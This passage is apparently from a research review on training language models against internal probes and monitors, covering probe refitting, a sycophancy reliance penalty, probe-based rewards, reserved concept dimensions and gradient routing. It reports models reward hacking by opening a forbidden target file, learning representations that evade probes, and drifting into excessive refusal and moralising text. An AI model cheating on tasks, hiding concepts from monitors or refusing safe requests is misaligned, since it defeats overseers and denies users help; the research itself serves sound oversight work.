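Updating the probes takes extra computation. The single linear probe needed 2,000 extra training steps after each model update, or 100,000 over a run. Each of these steps takes little computation because the probe is small. The model also has to process the 1,500 labelled answers again after each update, which adds up to 75,000 passes over existing text in a run that generates only 800 new answers. Libon and colleagues updated the probes after every step, so their results do not show how much less often a developer could update them.

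The method needs relatively few labels. In a comparison on Mistral with 500 to 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it gave better trade-offs than DPO, a standard way of training on such pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the two were about equal.

However, the labelled answers stay the same throughout training. Refitting can follow the concept as it moves, but it cannot train the probe on a kind of harm that the examples do not include. For example, even before the model's training, new honesty probes reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on data like their training examples but only 0.73 on the benchmark used to test honesty. After the model's training, they reached 0.69 to 0.72 on that benchmark.

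Updating the probe also does not keep the original one reliable as a monitor. In the rerun by Fel and colleagues, the original probe became unreliable under both regimes. After 400 training updates on Mistral, its AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87 at that point, so a developer could continue monitoring by refitting the probe. Longer training also damaged the model's output. After 1,000 updates, Mistral answered one harmful request with fragments of words.

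Frequent refitting could make the model encode harmfulness nonlinearly, as the toy network did. Fel and colleagues found little sign of this. A nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a linear probe's, about the same gap as in a model trained without the penalty.

The difference may come from what the task rewards. In the toy network, no other feature could replace the unwanted one, so losing it always reduced accuracy, and training kept pushing the network to rebuild it. In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label perfectly, so a classifier can reach the same training accuracy without using the background. The objective used by Libon and colleagues has no term that rewards harmful answers. Both studies tested updated penalties in settings where the network could satisfy the task and the penalty together.

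Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, studied a case where the task does reward the penalised behaviour, but they used only fixed probes. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, on toxic online comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. Toxic answers rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, whether they used one probe or rotated through ten. This three-point difference comes from a single run and 100 prompts, so the penalty may have had no effect. After fine-tuning with the penalty, new probes detected toxicity about as well as they did after fine-tuning without it. Repeating the experiment with updated probes would be a harder test of updated penalties.

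In BLOCK-EM, Ustaomeroglu and Qu added newly found latents to the penalty after misalignment had returned. This restored only some of the protection, and the fine-tuning data still rewarded a narrow harmful behaviour. They updated the list of penalised latents only once, so more frequent updates might have worked better.

Even a successful penalty's effect can disappear when training continues without it. Libon and colleagues fine-tuned their trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations without the probes. Harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in the model trained with 16 updated probes, while the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at about 0.12. The researchers suggest that the trained models were still the original compliant model plus a small LoRA update, which further training could easily override, but they did not test this explanation.

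## Constraining what a model uses, what it is rewarded for, or where it stores a concept

Most of the constraints described so far limit how active a concept is inside the model, so training can favor representing the concept in activations that the constraint does not measure. A developer can instead limit how much the output depends on the concept, use a probe's score to lower the reward for generated text, or train the model to keep the concept in a known location.

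### Penalising reliance during preference training

A reliance penalty allows a model to encode a concept but discourages its output from depending on that concept. Fel and colleagues used such penalties to make image classifiers ignore the background. They also applied one to a form of sycophancy in which a language model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

The setting comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues' *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly and challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an appeal to expert opinion. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers the model then changed to wrong ones. For OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimisation (DPO).

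DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. It increases the margin

m = β [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π_ref is the probability before DPO, and β sets the scale. For about half of the OLMo 3 pairs, a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained on pairs from these two models with the labels swapped, the sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%, so the trained model had apparently picked up the difference between the two writers.

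Almost none of the pairs shows the behaviour. Only 4% contain more than one turn, and a user corrects a fact in just 11 examples. To find pairs that might teach sycophancy indirectly, Blank and colleagues compared the difference between each pair's activations with the change that DPO had caused on the test questions. Removing the 60,000 pairs whose differences were most similar to that change did not reduce sycophancy. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough for the full effect, so the data contain the signal many times over.

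Fel and colleagues left the data unchanged and penalised the margin's dependence on a sycophancy direction v at layer 17 of 32. They used the Gradient × Input penalty from the image experiments, with the margin m in place of the classifier's score. If the margin is linear in the activation h, the product inside the penalty, (∇m·v)(h·v), is exactly the part of the margin that would disappear if h's component along v were removed. They computed v from 4,706 conversations, as the difference in means between those in which the model before DPO had given in to an objection and those in which it had kept its answer.

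With this penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, while the model kept the benchmark improvements from DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data, adjusting the reward for individual answers and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less overall.

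The penalty worked even when the direction stayed fixed, unlike most of the fixed constraints in earlier sections. The small-network theory may explain why, since it predicts that a blocked concept regrows at a rate proportional to its correlation with the task error. The penalised models reached nearly the same training loss as ordinary DPO without becoming more sycophantic, so the preference data created little pressure to rebuild the concept.

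In a run that refitted the direction every 10 steps, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe stayed perfect. Some of the signal had moved to an orthogonal direction, but the part along the original direction remained larger.

The probes could have achieved their perfect score by detecting apologies. The 96 pairs of test replies came from templates, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" and "I understand the concern, but my answer does not change", and the probes used the average activation over this wording. The result shows that the model still encodes the stance of a reply it is given, but not that a probe could detect an inclination to give in before the model has written anything.

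It is also unclear whether the penalty worked by reducing the model's reliance on sycophancy. Fel and colleagues copied layers from a penalised model into the ordinary DPO model. Copying five consecutive layers that ended at or just after the penalised layer produced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, whereas copying single layers from after that point produced none. If the later layers had stopped using sycophancy, copying them should have reduced it. The change seems to lie mainly in the layers that write the activation. This is possible because training can also lower the Gradient × Input penalty by shrinking h·v. A penalty based on adding noise along v, which does not contain the factor h·v, failed to separate sycophancy from the benefits of DPO.

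In the earlier example with w = (1, 0) and u = (1, 1)/√2, the activation (1, −1) satisfied a penalty on activity along u. It also satisfies the Gradient × Input penalty, because u·h is zero. The plain Gradient penalty, (w·u)², is one half whatever the activation, so training has to change the readout to reduce it and cannot just adjust the coordinate that the readout ignores.

The model can still avoid the penalty by changing its readout. With w = (1, −1), the gradient penalty is zero, but the first coordinate affects the score as before. Penalizing reliance on one direction therefore leaves other sufficient directions available, and training can re-encode the concept along them if the task rewards it. Such a penalty has not failed just because the information remains readable elsewhere.

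### Using a probe score only as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. A developer can subtract a probe's score from the reward. Suppose a model writes a harmful answer with probability p and a harmless one otherwise, and the probe scores them 2 and −2. The expected score is

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2.

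Lowering p reduces this score by changing the behaviour. If gradients can also pass through the probe into the model's activations, training can instead move the harmful answer's own score from 2 to −2 and leave p unchanged.

For an answer y with score s and probability π(y), the gradient of the expected score has one term for each option:

∇E[s] = E[s ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s].

The first term changes which answers the model writes. The second term changes how the probe scores a given answer, and a developer can remove this term by treating the score as a constant during the update. The activations can still move, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations. To keep this movement from affecting the reward, the developer can get the score by running the text through a frozen model, so that the score depends only on the words.

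### The forbidden file

Fel and colleagues tested these options on Qwen3.5-9B in a number game called Countdown. The model reads some numbers from a file and combines them arithmetically to reach a target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target, and it includes an instruction not to open a second file that contains the exact target. A correct first attempt earns a reward of 1, a correct second attempt earns 0.9, and failure earns nothing.

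The model can earn the full reward either by opening the forbidden file or honestly, because the target is always the lowest number in the interval. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a score along a random direction made no difference. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

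The internal score was the highest component along a chosen direction at any token, compared with other attempts at the same problem. The direction came from either a linear probe or a difference of means. Every version of this penalty nearly eliminated the forbidden reads within about ten updates, and honest solutions rose to 96–98%.

The original probe lost more accuracy when gradients passed through the score during training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, started at 0.98. After 150 updates with those gradients, it was 0.57, only slightly better than chance. Without them, it was between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case, so the concept was still linearly readable even where the original probe had failed. Each trained model read attempts written by the untrained model, so these results do not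 measure how well the probe would detect new kinds of cheating in a trained model's own text.

The training also affected a chess task that the models had not trained on, where a forbidden file contained the best move. The model opened this file in 30% of episodes before training and in 99% after ordinary Countdown training. Models trained with an internal score opened it in at most 0.4% of episodes. The model whose reward used a separate frozen scorer had the highest honest solve rate, 71%.

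Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, obtained similar results with GPT-OSS-20B on coding problems where a program could get full marks by exploiting the tests. They trained a monitor on the original model's activations and then froze it. Training guided by the monitor kept cheating near zero, even when it ran for twice the usual length. Rewards based on the frozen monitor worked across random seeds, while penalising its score directly was less reliable. The monitor also remained accurate on a model that had learned to cheat through ordinary reinforcement learning, with an AUROC of 0.995 for individual tokens, so reinforcement learning alone does not necessarily make a monitor obsolete.

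Using the probe only as a reward removes the direct gradient, which reduces the pressure on the representation, but the model can still learn to evade the probe. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that an ordinary reward penalty was enough for a small model to learn representations that did so.

### Rewards against harmful answers

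In Countdown, the task reward still specified the goal. Fel and colleagues also tried replacing the task reward with an internal score, plus a second term to preserve ordinary behaviour. A frozen copy of the original model computed this score, which was the component of its activations along a difference-of-means direction for harmfulness. They used the same Mistral model and modified Llama model as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which instead sends gradients from a probe loss through the activations.

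The table compares this reward with the probe loss. Harmfulness is the StrongREJECT score, from 0 to 1. The third column gives this score when an attacker forces the model to begin its response by complying.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | With a forced opening | Safe prompts answered | Original probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.70 | 0.81 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, probe loss | 0.16 | 0.21 | 98% | 0.64 |
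| Mistral, reward only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.71 | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, probe loss | 0.19 | 0.21 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward only | 0.01 | 0.02 | 86% | 0.85 |

The reward produced less harmful models and preserved the original probe much better, but it also made the models refuse more safe requests. The selected Mistral checkpoint only just met the requirement to answer 80% of safe prompts. On safe prompts that Fel and colleagues had not used for selection, it answered 67%, down from 91% before training. It may therefore be less harmful partly because it refuses more often. Comparing models at equal refusal rates would show how much this contributes.

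The two methods also use different directions, so the table does not isolate the effect of the gradients. Other experiments separate these factors for monitoring. When Fel and colleagues used the probe itself as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When they added a probe loss with gradients to a training objective that had used only a frozen scorer, the AUROC dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Most of these results come from a single run per setting, but they all suggest that the gradients are the main cause of the damage.

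The choice of direction mattered more for harmfulness. With a frozen scorer and a forced opening, the difference of means gave scores of 0.04 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama, while rewards based on probes gave at least 0.31. A probe that separates existing examples well can still miss harmful text that the model learns to produce during training, even when the probe is frozen.

Gradients through the probe could also lower the loss without changing the direction of the activations. The activations grew longer until some exceeded twice their normal length, and the experiment excluded those tokens from the loss. A low loss could therefore mean that activations had grown too long for the penalty to apply.

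Longer training exposed the weakness of the frozen scorer, as the models learned to produce useless text that scored as harmless. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, harmfulness was still about 0.01 and the original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85. But the models now responded to harmful requests with long moralising passages or strings of refusal phrases, which were often ungrammatical and ran to the length limit. Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts, and Llama only 58%.

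A frozen scorer prevents the model from evading the reward by re-encoding harmfulness or by using components that its later layers ignore, because neither changes the score of a given text. It does not remove the other directions inside the model that can produce harmful answers. The output is also redundant, since many different texts can receive the same score and only some of them are good answers.

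### Storing a concept in reserved dimensions

Redundancy would be less of a problem if a model kept each concept in one known place. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) tried to make Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, do this. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions of its residual stream as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A flag was meant to have a fixed positive value when the answer required knowledge of its concept and to be zero otherwise.

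The training had two stages. In the first, the experimenters wrote the correct values into the reserved dimensions at every layer, so the model could learn to use the flags before it had to produce them. In the second, they stopped supplying the values and added a position loss to the ordinary language-modelling loss:

L = L_CE + λ_t · mean[(h_d − ĥ_d)²].

Here h_d is the value in reserved dimension d, ĥ_d is its target, and the mean is over the reserved dimensions and all layers. The coefficient λ_t increased during training. All the model's weights could change, and the other 3,056 dimensions were unconstrained.

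The model learned to set the flags correctly from about the fifth layer onwards, and it used them when generating text. When Ye and Cui asked for a funny story and forced the flags for dogs, animals and programming on, the model wrote about a dog learning to code. When they asked for its favourite animal with the animal flag off and the food flag on, it wrote about cooking.

This is surprising because the position loss doesn't require the model to use the flags. The model could have set them correctly and kept relying on its old representations. Ye and Cui explain the result by limited capacity. A second copy of a concept takes up room that the model could use for something else. Once a flag supplies the concept reliably, the model can reduce its language-modelling loss by reusing that room, and the old copy gradually weakens.

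To test this, they trained linear probes at layer 10. The probes could read all 3,072 dimensions in the original model, but only the 3,056 dimensions outside the flags in the trained model. Finance, which had no flag, served as a control.

| Concept | Original model, all dimensions | Trained model, outside the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
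| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (control) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Accuracy outside the flags fell by an average of 10.4 points for the five concepts, compared with 1.6 points for finance. The old representations had become harder to read, but most of the information remained. If chance is 50%, the average advantage over chance fell from 32.3 to 21.9 points, so about two thirds of it remained overall and about 90% remained for programming.

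The control concept, finance, is also weaker than it looks, because the 50,000 training texts were written around the five flagged concepts and not around finance. Fine-tuning on these texts might therefore have changed the representations of the five concepts even without flags. A model trained on the same texts without the position loss would be a better comparison. The probes were also linear and read only one layer, so they could have missed information that moved into a nonlinear code or to another layer.

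Limited capacity is a plausible cause of the erosion, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. Once a flag supplies the concept, the concept's correlation with the task error is close to zero, so under the small-network theory, training does not push the model to learn another copy. That alone would not erode an existing copy, which requires some further pressure, such as competition for capacity or interference with other features.

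Ye and Cui support the capacity argument by reserving more dimensions and measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 11.04 for the original model, 11.16 with 16 reserved dimensions, 12.04 with 64 and 12.22 with 128. It rose as more dimensions were reserved, but not in proportion to their number. Adding 48 dimensions to the first 16 raised it by 0.88, while adding another 64 raised it by only 0.18.

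Forcing the flags does not show whether the old copies still work as backups. The model learned in training that zero means a concept is absent, so setting a flag to zero gives it false information instead of removing information. A better test would be to train the model to treat a flag as missing, or to replace the flag with an uninformative value, and then check whether the remaining representation takes over. The published examples show strong control over a few answers, but they don't show how often forcing the flags succeeds.

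The larger doubt is whether the method would work for safety, because the five concepts were harmless and nothing rewarded the model for hiding them. If a flag marked deception and a developer penalised the model whenever the flag was on, the model would benefit from leaving it off and using another representation, as long as deception still helped with the task. The correlation with the task error would return, and the small-network theory predicts that a new encoding would start to grow. The position loss would discourage this only on examples where someone had correctly labelled the deception.

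Reserved dimensions therefore address both readable copies of a concept and alternative directions that the model already uses, though in the experiment they reduced the copies without eliminating them. The developer also doesn't have to search for the concept's direction. However, reserved dimensions do not prevent the model from re-encoding the concept once the task rewards doing so.

### Choosing which weights learn a behaviour

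A developer can try to prevent copies from forming by controlling which weights learn from each example. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) updates only a designated set of weights on examples of an unwanted capability, by setting the gradients for all other weights to zero. On ordinary examples, the method runs the model with the designated weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Deleting the designated weights should then remove the capability with little other damage.

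*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning with two adapters, one to keep and one to remove. When a detector finds unintended behaviour, training updates only the removable adapter and doubles that update to keep the total pressure on the model about the same.

The weights that the developer keeps receive no gradient from the flagged examples, so this approach does not depend on limited capacity to erode duplicates. However, the detector has to find those examples, because unintended behaviour that it misses can also update the permanent weights, and deleting the other weights will not remove what the permanent ones have learned.
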